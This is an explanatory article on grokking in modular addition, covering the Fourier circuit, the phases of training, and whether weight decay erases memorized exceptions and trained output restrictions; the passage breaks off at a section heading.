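# Does weight decay erase memorized exceptions during grokking?

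## What is the cleanup phase of grokking, and what is an exception to the learned rule?

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training examples. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. According to *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026), a network usually gets its training examples right early, shows no apparent change for a long stretch, and then becomes more accurate on unseen examples, often abruptly. Many explanations rely heavily on weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In one influential account, the network first finds the general rule, and then weight decay removes the mechanism it had used to memorize its examples, in what is called the cleanup phase. The same process might also remove exceptions, which are training examples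 whose labels differ from the rule's answer.

### Modular addition

The standard task for studying grokking is modular addition, computing (a + b) mod p for two whole numbers a and b below p. "Mod p" means the remainder after division by p, so sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With p = 113, 50 + 60 gives 110, but 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a setup that most later work follows. With p = 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They trained on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. Their network was a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 512 hidden neurons. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show that 6 follows 5. For every pair, the network produces 113 logits, one score for each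 possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction. Training lowers the loss, which is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the labelled answer and about 4.7 when it spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers.

The experiments used the AdamW optimizer with a weight decay strength, λ, of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. At these settings, decay alone multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight that nothing in the training data sustains loses almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps.

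Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. Only after around 10,000 epochs did test accuracy rise to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training examples, which in this set-up is a single step.)

### How the Fourier circuit adds

Nanda and colleagues analyzed the trained weights and found that the network had by then learned a general algorithm, the Fourier circuit, which uses trigonometry to turn numbers into angles and add the angles.

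At frequency k, each unit corresponds to a turn of w = 2πk/113 radians, or 44.60° for k = 14. Since 113 units make exactly k full turns, the angles repeat every 113 units, as sums modulo 113 do.

Take a = 100 and b = 30. The first layer of the network supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. A hundred units come to 140.18° once the whole turns drop out, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. Thirty units come to 258.05°, with cosine −0.207 and sine −0.978. The middle of the network then combines these four values by the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

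- cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = 0.1590 + 0.6265 = 0.7855
- sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb = −0.1326 + 0.7514 = 0.6188

These are the cosine and sine of 38.23°, which is the angle of 17. The network has added the two numbers without yet naming the sum. To name it, the output weights compute a score for every candidate answer c:

- cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

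The score is exactly 1 at c = 17 and lower everywhere else. It is 0.712 at c = 18 but 0.998 at c = 25, because eight units at this frequency make almost a full turn. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from certain wrong ones, so the network needs several. At k = 35, the score for c = 25 is −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies gives 2 for c = 17 and 0.008 for c = 25. Nanda and colleagues' network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the total is 5 for c = 17 and about 1.4 for c = 25.

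The evidence for this description is unusually good. Sums of these five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and 433 of the 512 hidden neurons each follow a single frequency closely. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss markedly. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the components outside the circuit were slightly harmful noise.

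*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such neurons combine in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron contributes a noisy signal at its own frequency, and with enough varied neurons most of the noise cancels, but some remains. In the paper's idealized network, the output for 100 + 30 has a tall peak at 17, the correct answer, and two peaks about half as high at 87 and 60, which are 2 × 100 and 2 × 30 mod 113.

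### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it earlier in training, while test accuracy was still poor. They used two altered versions of the loss. Both start by rewriting the logits, over all pairs (a, b), as a sum of waves.

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with the Fourier circuit alone. It is calculated after removing everything except a constant and the waves that belong to a + b at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is calculated after removing the key frequencies and keeping the rest, and it is measured only on the training examples. Memorized answers spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network still gets its training answers from memory, and a high one means that it depends on the Fourier circuit.

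| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | begins to fall | rises | both flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | test loss drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network moves from one way of producing its training answers to another, but for 8,000 epochs the ordinary curves show no sign of the change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) later showed in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a flat training loss doesn't mean a network has stopped changing. In 20 runs on addition mod 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% over a stretch of training that they had fixed beforehand, while test accuracy climbed from zero to above 90%.

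In the cleanup phase, the sum of the squared weights falls sharply after a gentle decline, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay is removing the memorizing circuit, the part of the network that stores answers to individual training examples. Both circuits give the right answers on the training set, but the Fourier circuit does so with smaller weights. Later authors call this advantage circuit efficiency, and *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) credits Varma and colleagues with the theory that weight decay drives a competition between the two circuits.

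Excluded loss rises during circuit formation and has levelled off by the time cleanup begins. By that measure, the network stopped relying on memorization for its training answers well before epoch 9,400, so the name "cleanup" can mislead about timing. Cleanup then removes the remnants of memorization, which were still large enough to cause wrong answers on new pairs.

### Does grokking need weight decay?

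In this account, weight decay pushes the network towards the Fourier circuit and afterwards clears away the memorizing circuit. Nanda and colleagues had direct evidence for the first effect. Their networks took much longer to grok with less decay, and did not grok at all without decay or some other form of regularization (methods that discourage needlessly large or complex weights).

Later work has strengthened this in some respects. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for networks trained on squared error. Weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, so some error remains even when every training answer is right, and this error keeps strengthening the Fourier features. Their theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × λ), so halving the decay doubles the delay. Networks trained on an 84 × 90 grid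 of settings followed this law. Pracher and colleagues point out that the law alone does not establish the mechanism, because linear models that learn no new features also obey it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that weight decay was the dominant control on grokking and was useful only within a narrow range. Its effect may depend on the optimizer. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), stronger decay sped up grokking under AdamW and a newer optimizer, Muon, but not clearly under plain Adam.

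However, several experiments have produced generalization with no weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces the stalling of ordinary runs without decay to computer arithmetic. Once a network has every training answer right, it can lower its loss further just by scaling up all its logits, which changes no answer. The logits grow until the exponentials for the wrong answers are too small to register when the computer adds them to the exponential for the right one. In the usual 32-bit format, adding anything below about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the learning signal from the correct answers vanishes, and progress stops. Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, with a version that grows more slowly. Their networks then grokked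 addition mod 113 from 40% of the pairs with λ = 0, even though the total size of the weights increased substantially. This suggests that decay helps an ordinary run at least partly by keeping the logits within the range that the arithmetic can handle.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, also trained a network to perfect test accuracy without decay. Responding directly to Nanda and colleagues, they argue that the network generalizes when it picks up the symmetries of addition, such as a + b = b + a, and that decay has a "supplementary role" in simplifying the result. However, their network saw 80% of all pairs, which makes the rule far easier to find, and Nanda and colleagues had already noted that the delay disappears when the training set is large enough. But when Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*,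 used the same share and gave a tenth of the training examples wrong labels, test accuracy without decay stayed at zero. They describe decay as a threshold that determines which neurons develop Fourier structure.

Two other papers offer weaker evidence than their wording suggests. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, say that their experiments refute the link between grokking and a cleanup driven by decay. Their networks did generalize without decay, but by distillation, learning to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked. Without such a teacher or decay, the same kind of network did not grok in 15,000 steps, even with the safer softmax of Prieto and colleagues. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can occur without decay and that too much decay can prevent a network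 from reaching a target accuracy. Their proof concerns a two-class toy model with one informative feature among many useless ones, so it shows that these effects are possible but not whether they occur in modular addition.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) calls weight decay "the engine of post-grok compression, not the engine of generalization". Xu took a network that had already grokked how to track the depth of nested parentheses and continued training it under different strengths of decay. Test accuracy was 0.982 with decay unchanged and 0.973 with decay switched off, though the overall size of the weights was more than twice as large without decay. The network evidently does not need decay to keep the rule once it has learned it. But this test covered only the parentheses task, and Xu's own results across four families of tasks, including modular arithmetic, suggest that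 decay does drive generalization. In those experiments, 24 of 24 runs grokked with decay and 0 of 24 without it.

Bertolotti and Cazzola report the same disagreement in the wider literature, where some authors find decay necessary and others find it only helpful. They add that the proposed mechanisms can operate together at different stages, which seems right. It is then fairly clear that the cleanup account's first claim, that networks need decay to find the general rule, holds only as a practical matter. Networks can find the rule without decay if they have plenty of data or numerically safer arithmetic, but they generally do not when they train on a minority of the pairs with a standard softmax, as in the ordinary set-up.

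The evidence still largely supports weight decay's second job, removing the memorizing circuit. The experiments without decay don't show that decay leaves this circuit alone when it is present, and Hwang and Park and Xu both say that decay simplifies or compresses the network after generalization. He et al. observed something close to cleanup in two-layer networks trained on 75% of the pairs mod 23. After memorization, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, decay was the dominant force and slowly brought test accuracy towards 100%. Pruning also occurs in the transformer, but the timing differs, since the weights as a whole were still growing in the two-layer networks when test loss fell.

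Learning the rule is therefore separate from discarding the memorized answers, and a network may do only the first. The weights grew in Prieto and colleagues' runs, which hints that this can happen, though total weight is only a rough measure of what a network stores.

### Exceptions and restrictions

In the experiments described so far, except for the wrong labels of Wang and colleagues, every training label agreed with the rule, so a network could drop its memorized answers and still fit the labels. An exception is an input whose trained answer differs from the answer the general rule gives. Suppose the training set contains the pair (100, 30) with the label 5. The rule gives 17, and the Fourier circuit will score 17 highest whatever the label is. For the network to answer 5, other weights must raise the score for 5 enough to overcome the lead of 17. A random wrong label is an exception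 of this kind, so experiments with wrong labels can help show whether weight decay erases memorized exceptions.

A restriction is a limit on what the network may answer, learned in training and stored as one or more exceptions. Suppose the network must never answer 42. The rule gives 42 for 113 of the 12,769 pairs, and a training set containing 30% of all pairs includes about 34 of those. The trainer labels each of these 0. The restriction then consists of about 34 exceptions that share a purpose and, in this case, a pattern.

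A developer may train a restriction into a network before the network learns the general ability that the restriction is meant to limit. If the network stores the restriction the same way it stores memorized cases, it might lose the restriction just as it gains the ability.

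## Why does weight decay remove memorization, and does the reason extend to exceptions?

Weight decay shrinks every weight at the same rate, so it can't by itself explain why the memorizing circuit disappears and the Fourier circuit stays. Training on the examples must keep rebuilding the Fourier circuit's weights but stop rebuilding the memorizing circuit's. Whether a restriction survives cleanup depends on whether training keeps rebuilding the weights that store its exceptions.

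### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave an influential account of this difference. They treat training as the minimization of a sum:

- total loss = training loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after every training answer is right, but they need larger weights, which raise the weight decay penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Strengthening an efficient circuit lowers the loss more for the same increase in the penalty, so it ends up stronger than a less efficient one.

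On this account, three conditions are enough for grokking: the task allows both a general circuit and a memorizing circuit that fit the training examples, the general circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. The network memorizes first because that is faster, then shifts weight to the general circuit because it is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by a learned strength. The memorizing table needed weights twice as large for the same logit but had a head start. The simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss, with the general table growing noticeably only from about step 2,500. Test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and the delay vanished when both tables could grow equally fast.

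How much of the memorizing circuit remains after training depends on how steeply logits rise with weights. In a simple network with κ layers of weights, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is 2 or more, the optimal solution uses only the most efficient circuit, while below 2 every circuit keeps some strength. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, for which the formula gives the memorizing table an eighth of the general table's strength. The theory therefore allows weight decay to remove memorization completely or only partly, depending on κ.

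To compare efficiencies in real networks, they trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 113. Some were given completely random labels, which they could only memorize. Others were given so many correct examples that the Fourier circuit supplied nearly all of their logits. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the number of examples grew, while the generalizing networks needed weights of the same size regardless. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap within single runs, where the sum of squared weights was 7.5 to 28.5 times as large at memorization as after grokking.

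Networks can grok without a fall in their total weight, however. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled networks' weights after every step to hold their overall size at a chosen value. The networks grokked at sizes from 15% below to 15% above the size at which unconstrained networks grok, though the wait grew exponentially with size. Efficiency can still explain this, because a network with a fixed total weight also gains by moving some of it from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one.

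### Critical dataset size

A general circuit already gives the right answer for any example added to the training set, while a memorizing circuit must grow to store it. Memorization should therefore need a smaller weight norm than the general circuit when the training set is very small, and a larger one when the set is large. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two norms are equal the critical dataset size.

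Varma and colleagues looked for it by training 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the crossover. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, as a network might if its two circuits were evenly matched. They also found that a network that has grokked goes back to memorizing if its training set shrinks far enough, which they call ungrokking. They call their explanation "oversimplified" because the starting weights and the course of training also affect which circuits a network finds.

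For exceptions, the theory's most useful prediction concerns decay strength. Doubling λ doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it shouldn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty. The critical dataset size should therefore be the same for weak and strong decay, provided λ is above zero. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in modular addition.

### Why an exception is different

This theory's proof about shares of weight assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training examples. This is a reasonable simplification for ordinary examples, since both circuits favour the same answer. It is false for an exception, because the Fourier circuit favours the rule's answer and only the memorizing circuit favours the label in the training data.

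The difference is in how strongly training reinforces a stored answer. Suppose only two answers matter for some input, and let the margin M be the trained answer's logit minus the other answer's logit. If the trained answer's logit rises by a small amount, the loss on that example falls by 1/(1 + exp(M)) times that amount. This fraction measures how strongly training maintains the stored answer against weight decay.

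If the Fourier circuit alone gives the trained answer to an ordinary example a lead of 10, the pull is about 0.000045. The memorized copy of the answer then has almost nothing left to contribute, and weight decay keeps shrinking its weights. If the circuit instead gives the rule answer a lead of 10 on an exception, then without a stored correction M is −10 and the pull is about 0.99995, some 22,000 times as strong. The growth of the Fourier circuit therefore makes memorized ordinary answers redundant but makes memorized exceptions more necessary for a low training loss.

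Cleanup replaces memorization with a general circuit, but no general circuit can replace a memorized exception. This is the main reason to doubt that cleanup must erase a restriction. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, an extreme case in which every label was arbitrary and no general circuit could take over. Those networks stored their labels despite weight decay, but they needed larger weights to do so.

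Varma and colleagues reason that a network must take on extra weight to fit a new training example that it fails to predict. An exception is always such an example, however well the network has learned the rule. But the restriction against answering 42 creates only about 34 exceptions among some 3,830 training pairs, so after cleanup the memorizing circuit has less than a hundredth as many answers to store as before. Each of those answers must now outscore the rule answer, which it didn't have to do before the Fourier circuit formed.

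Decay strength, λ, also matters for exceptions in a way that it doesn't for ordinary examples. With ordinary examples, weight decay penalizes both competing circuits, so λ cancels out when their penalties are compared. With an exception, the network can avoid the penalty on the extra circuit by getting one training example wrong. Raising λ increases that penalty without changing the loss from the wrong answer, so above some λ, keeping the circuit should give a higher total loss than dropping it.

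### Minimizing weight at zero loss

Theory supports the survival of exceptions most strongly in the limit of very weak decay. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Muşat (2025) proves a result for networks that have memorized their training set perfectly, as the learning rate and λ both approach zero. The training loss keeps the network arbitrarily close to the set of weights that give zero training loss, while decay moves it within that set in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest.

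Muşat illustrates this with a two-weight model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any pair of weights that adds up to 2 has zero loss. Starting from (−1, 1), the model quickly reaches about (0, 2), which fits the example but gets most other sums wrong. Weight decay then moves it along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to (1, 1), where the sum of squared weights has fallen from 4 to 2 and the model adds any two numbers correctly.

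We can add an exception to this model with a third weight that acts only when the input carries a special mark, and a second training example in which the marked input 1 + 1 has the label 5. Zero loss now requires w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 3. The model first reaches about (0, 2, 3), and decay then takes it to (1, 1, 3). It has learned to add, and the third weight hasn't shrunk because any reduction would raise the training loss. An exception that remains in the training data therefore constrains cleanup just as every ordinary example does.

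Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a more general version. They show that training has a fast phase, in which the network fits the data almost as if there were no decay, and a slow phase, starting at a time of order 1/λ, in which the weights shrink while the fit holds. In one experiment, they trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table built from three hidden components, showing it half of the entries. The model matched the visible entries early, using many spurious components. Much later, decay removed all but three components, and those approached the true ones. If one of the visible entries had been falsified, the model would have had to keep fitting it like the rest. The theorem guarantees only that the weights approach a point where no small move along the zero-loss set would shrink them further, and these may not be the smallest possible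 weights.

Muşat's proof also gives a condition under which decay cannot overturn any stored answer. When training proceeds in infinitesimal steps, the training loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights can never rise. The training loss is zero at perfect memorization, so from then on it can't exceed λ times the sum of the squared weights at that moment. Suppose the loss is the summed squared error, with a target of 1 for the trained answer and 0 for all others. To overturn a stored answer, decay must bring its output down to the level of another, which makes the loss at least 0.5. This can't happen if λ is below 0.5 divided by the sum of the squared weights at memorization. If that sum is 3,000, the guarantee holds only for λ below about 0.00017, which is very weak decay.

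### Where this limit fails

Neither theorem covers cross-entropy, the training loss in the usual experiments. This loss never quite reaches zero, and Boursier and colleagues describe its set of perfect solutions as lying "at infinity". A related result covers part of this gap. According to *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), networks trained with little regularization approach the solution that makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for weights of a given size. An exception in the training set would count towards that minimum like any other example, so very weak decay should again protect it. But the proof that this solution consists of Fourier features assumes a complete data set with correct labels, and the form of the solution with exceptions is still unknown.

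The weight decay used in practice isn't infinitesimal either. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that cross-entropy with weight decay can level off well above zero while every training answer is right, since a right answer only needs a positive margin. On addition mod 113, perfect training accuracy is compatible with any loss between zero and 4.7. Decay can therefore shrink an exception's margin for a long time before the margin crosses zero and the network's answer changes.

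Pracher and colleagues calculated how much error remains at a finite decay strength, assuming squared error and fixed network features. They split the target into components and found that decay leaves a fraction Dλ/(Λ + Dλ) of each one unlearned. Here Λ measures how strongly the current features can express the component, D plays the same role as κ above, and λ is the decay strength relative to the scale of the loss. The unlearned fraction is therefore largest for components that the features express weakly. If the correction for an exception behaves like one of these components, the exception's trained answer ties with the rule answer when half of the correction is missing, which happens at Dλ = Λ. An isolated exception probably has a small Λ in a network whose features have become Fourier waves, so it would be among the first things lost as decay gets stronger. Even stronger decay can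 stop the network from fitting its ordinary examples too.

A smaller gap is that the proofs require smooth functions, and the common ReLU activation has a kink. Boursier and colleagues still saw the same two phases in a ReLU network. The proofs also exclude certain degenerate points on the zero-loss set. Muşat argues that a network has zero probability of reaching these points, while Boursier and colleagues regard them as an open problem.

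### A break-even calculation

A worked example shows what happens at finite decay strengths. Suppose that half of all pairs mod 113 are in the training set, which gives n = 6,384 examples, and that one of them is an exception. The Fourier circuit gives the rule answer a lead of 10 on this input. A separate exception circuit with weights of total size r (the square root of the sum of their squares) adds r³ to the logit of the trained answer. The cube corresponds to three layers of weights. The part of the total loss that depends on r is then:

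- (1/n) log(1 + exp(10 − r³)) + (λ/2) r²

The first term is the exception's contribution to the average training loss, counting only the trained answer and the rule answer. The second is the price of the circuit. At a minimum with a working circuit, the two slopes cancel, which requires:

- λ = 3r / (n (1 + exp(r³ − 10)))

The table below shows the solutions for several decay strengths. Costs are multiplied by n for readability, and the cost with no circuit is 10.00.

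| λ | Logit added by the circuit | Lead of the trained answer | Cost with the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12.29 | 2.29 | 1.80 |
| 0.0003 | 10.91 | 0.91 | 5.05 |
| 0.0005 | 10.03 | 0.03 | 8.10 |
| 0.0006 | 9.59 | −0.41 | 9.56 |
| 0.0007 | 9.09 | −0.91 | 10.98 |
| 0.0008 | 8.35 | −1.65 | 12.34 |
| 0.0009 | no such minimum | – | – |

The trained answer stops being the model's top answer when the added logit drops to 10, at r = 2.154 and λ = 0.00051. The total loss is still lower with the circuit than without it at that point, because the circuit reduces the loss on the exception even when the trained answer doesn't win. Having no circuit gives a lower total loss only once λ reaches 0.00063, where the added logit is 9.45. Even then the circuit remains, because any small reduction in its weights would raise the total loss. It collapses at λ = 0.00086, where the right-hand side of the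 equation reaches its highest value, at r = 1.913. Above that λ, weight decay is stronger than the gradient from the exception at every circuit size.

If k of the 6,384 examples are copies of the same exception, the first term is k times as large, and so is every threshold. With ten copies, the trained answer survives up to λ = 0.0051. Adding ordinary examples lowers the thresholds because the exception then makes up a smaller share of the average loss, and doubling n this way halves each threshold.

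Below the point of collapse, the outcome also depends on whether the network already had a working exception circuit. A circuit of size zero is always stable, because a very small circuit of size r adds a logit of order r³ but incurs a weight decay penalty of order r². To grow, the circuit must first exceed a size of roughly nλ/3, which is 0.64 at λ = 0.0003 and 1.49 at λ = 0.0007. A network that had a working circuit when λ rose to 0.0007 keeps a weakened one, while a network that never had one doesn't acquire it. Both give the rule answer, but if λ then drops to 0.0003, the first network returns to the trained answer with a lead of 0.91 and the second stays with the rule answer. Ordinary grokking runs memorize first, so they normally start with the exception circuit in place, which favours its survival.

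This all-or-nothing behaviour comes from the cube. With only two layers of weights, the circuit adds r², and both the gain and the penalty depend on r² alone, so there is a single minimum at each decay strength. The trained answer loses its lead at λ = 1/n, or 0.00016, and the circuit shrinks continuously to nothing at about 2/n, regardless of history. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that the competition between prediction error and weight size produces the same contrast, with a gradual transition in networks with one hidden layer and an abrupt one in deeper networks. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derived the same contrast for networks without nonlinear activations. In the deeper ones, each abrupt transition occurs where the losses of two separate minima cross, as they do at 0.00063 in the example.

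Trained networks also show such jumps. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports that raising the penalty strength by less than 0.01 made a network jump to a less accurate state, and it links such jumps to networks unlearning particular features. In *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the outcome depended on a network's history, as networks that stayed in training while the penalty changed kept their accurate solution at strengths where some freshly initialized networks failed to find it. None of these experiments involved exceptions to a rule, but they make it plausible that the abruptness in the example isn't just a product of the example's simplicity.

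The thresholds are not predictions for any real network, because the scale of r is arbitrary. The example assumes that a circuit of size 1 adds a logit of 1. A circuit that needs twice the weight for every logit has thresholds a quarter as high. For comparison, in the networks of Truong, Doan and colleagues, the total size of the weights at grokking was between 42 and 67, depending on the modulus. The order of the three thresholds and their proportionality to k don't depend on the scale.

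The example also fixes the rule answer's lead at 10 for every decay strength. In a real network, stronger decay also weakens the Fourier circuit, and training on the exception works somewhat against the rule answer. A smaller lead does not protect the exception in this model. With a lead of 5, the trained answer loses at λ = 0.00040 instead of 0.00051, because memorizing the exception removes less training loss and a small circuit is less efficient than a large one when logits grow with the cube of the weights.

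### AdamW's decay is not a penalty

The most serious limitation is that the grokking experiments of Nanda and colleagues and of Varma and colleagues used AdamW, where weight decay is not equivalent to adding (λ/2) r² to the loss. In plain gradient descent, adding that penalty has the same effect as shrinking each weight by a fixed fraction at every step. For each weight, AdamW divides the gradient (the slope of the loss) by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, so the step is about equally long whether the gradient is large or tiny. It then shrinks the weight separately, without this division, whereas the gradient of a penalty in the loss would be divided too.

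*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) shows that if AdamW converges while using the whole training set at each step, it converges to a point that satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the original training loss, subject to a limit of 1/λ on the size of each individual weight. The result does not involve the sum of squares. With λ = 1, the limit is 1. The figures that Truong, Doan and colleagues give for their network trained on addition mod 59 imply a typical weight of about 0.19 at grokking, so most weights were far from the limit. The theorem describes where training would eventually converge, and networks may grok and remove memorization long before that.

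Xie and Li also recall that multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change the course of training under AdamW, so the thresholds above don't carry over to it. If the loss were a sum over the training examples instead of an average, the first term in the example would be 6,384 times as large, and so would every threshold. The trained answer would then persist up to λ = 3.2, whereas under AdamW the same change would make no difference.

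The effect on exceptions could be large. If a weight serves only one exception, its gradient comes from that exception alone, and the division cancels both the factor 1/n and the number of copies k. AdamW would then rebuild this weight almost as strongly as one that serves thousands of examples, and a rare exception could withstand much stronger decay than the calculation suggests. But most weights in a small network probably serve many examples at once. The exception supplies only a small part of a shared weight's gradient, so its share of the data matters again. The contrast between exceptions and redundant memories should persist in either case, because AdamW usually adds about 10⁻⁸ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The pull from an ordinary example with a margin of 10, averaged over 6,384 examples, is about 7 × 10⁻⁹, small enough for that constant to damp the step, while the pull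 from an uncorrected exception is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The choice of optimizer can determine whether a network groks at all. Truong, Truong and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent never produced grokking at settings where AdamW reliably did. A decay strength at which exceptions disappear is therefore meaningful only if the optimizer is also specified, and a value of λ from an AdamW experiment can't be compared directly with one from a calculation that treats decay as a penalty.

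## What happened when networks were trained on a rule with exceptions?

Memorized exceptions can survive weight decay, but stronger decay can remove them while the rule remains. Both results come from experiments with label noise, in which some training examples have random wrong labels. Those labels stayed in the training set throughout, so every training step still rewarded the network for reproducing them.

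### The first outlier experiment

This line of work began with the first report of grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) picked k training examples at random, with k from 10 to 3,000, and replaced their answers with answers from other training examples. They called the altered examples outliers. They used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters and by default trained it with AdamW for up to 100,000 steps. Their default weight decay (λ = 1) and learning rate (0.001) were the values that Nanda and colleagues later used.

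They considered two ways the experiment could fail. The network might learn the rule and apply it to the outliers as well, or it might memorize the outliers and never learn the rule. They report that the first failure never happened, because every run reached 100% training accuracy "at some point". A large number of outliers made the rule harder to learn, and networks then had to train on a larger share of all pairs to generalize. But up to 1,000 outliers made little difference. That would be about a fifth of the training set if a network trained on half of a 97 × 97 table of pairs.

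This suggests that a network can hold both a rule and its exceptions under ordinary decay, but "at some point" could also describe a network that fitted its outliers after 1,000 steps and lost them after 50,000. Power and colleagues asked whether networks had room for both and concluded that they had plenty, but did not ask whether decay would erase the outliers later.

### Losing exceptions under strong decay

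Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, followed the exceptions to the end of training. They used addition mod 97, put half of the 9,409 pairs in the training set, and gave 35% of the training examples random labels, which makes about 1,650 exceptions among 4,700 examples. Their network had 500 hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. This unusual choice makes it possible to write a Fourier circuit as an exact formula. They trained it on squared error for 2,000 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01.

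The result depended on the strength of the decay:

| λ | Shrinkage per step | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | near 100% | near 100% | coexistence |
| 5 | 5% | between 70% and 90% | near 100% | partial inversion |
| 15 | 15% | about 65% | near 100% | full inversion |
| 20 | 20% | falls to chance | reaches 100%, then falls to chance | collapse |

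In coexistence, the network applies the rule to new pairs and still gives the trained answers on its exceptions. In an inversion, it gives the rule's answer on some or all of the exceptions. This is called an inversion because accuracy is, unusually, higher on unseen pairs than on the training set. At λ = 15, the network answered the exceptions with sums that contradicted the labels it was still training on.

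The coexistence at λ = 0 contrasts with the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose transformers never grokked without some form of regularization. The loss function and the type of neuron probably explain much of the difference, since Doshi and colleagues found that their networks needed more regularization when they used cross-entropy or ReLU neurons. This setting is the least informative about cleanup, because there was no weight decay to erase the exceptions.

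The runs with decay are more informative because the network learned the rule before it lost the exceptions. Doshi and colleagues report that the network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both the training set and unseen pairs while it still stored the exceptions. It lost them only afterwards, when training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%. Learning the rule therefore didn't itself displace the exceptions. A network can also reach high accuracy on new pairs before decay has removed all memorization, while it still stores more than 1,600 wrong answers.

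The partial inversion at λ = 5 is unlikely to be a full inversion that was still in progress when the run ended. At 5% decay per step, a weight that training doesn't sustain halves in about 14 steps, and the run lasted almost 150 times that long. Training must have kept rebuilding the weights behind the exceptions that survived. The sequence also fits the theory of finite decay strengths, which suggests that as decay rises, a network loses isolated exceptions before it loses the rule.

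The categories are broader than their names suggest. If a network answers all its ordinary training examples correctly, its training accuracy is 65% plus 35% times the share of exceptions it keeps. Doshi and colleagues call a result coexistence when training and test accuracy are both at least 90%, so the network needs to keep only 71% of its exceptions. They call it full inversion when training accuracy is below 70%, so the network can still keep up to 14% of them.

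The criterion cannot detect the loss of rare exceptions. If exceptions make up 10% of the training set or less, a network can forget all of them, keep a training accuracy of 90% or more, and still count as a case of coexistence. The restriction against answering 42 accounts for less than 1% of a typical training set, so only accuracy measured on the exceptions alone can show whether the network still follows it.

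Doshi and colleagues also varied the share of pairs in the training set from 10% to 90% and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 90%. More training data made the rule more robust to wrong labels, and stronger decay let the network generalize from fewer pairs. When the training set was large, partial inversion occurred even at λ = 0. Smaller training batches also strengthened inversion without any decay. A network can therefore lose exceptions for reasons other than weight decay. Limited capacity seems to be one of them, because a network with ten times as many neurons showed no partial inversion at λ = 0.

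### The collapse at the highest decay

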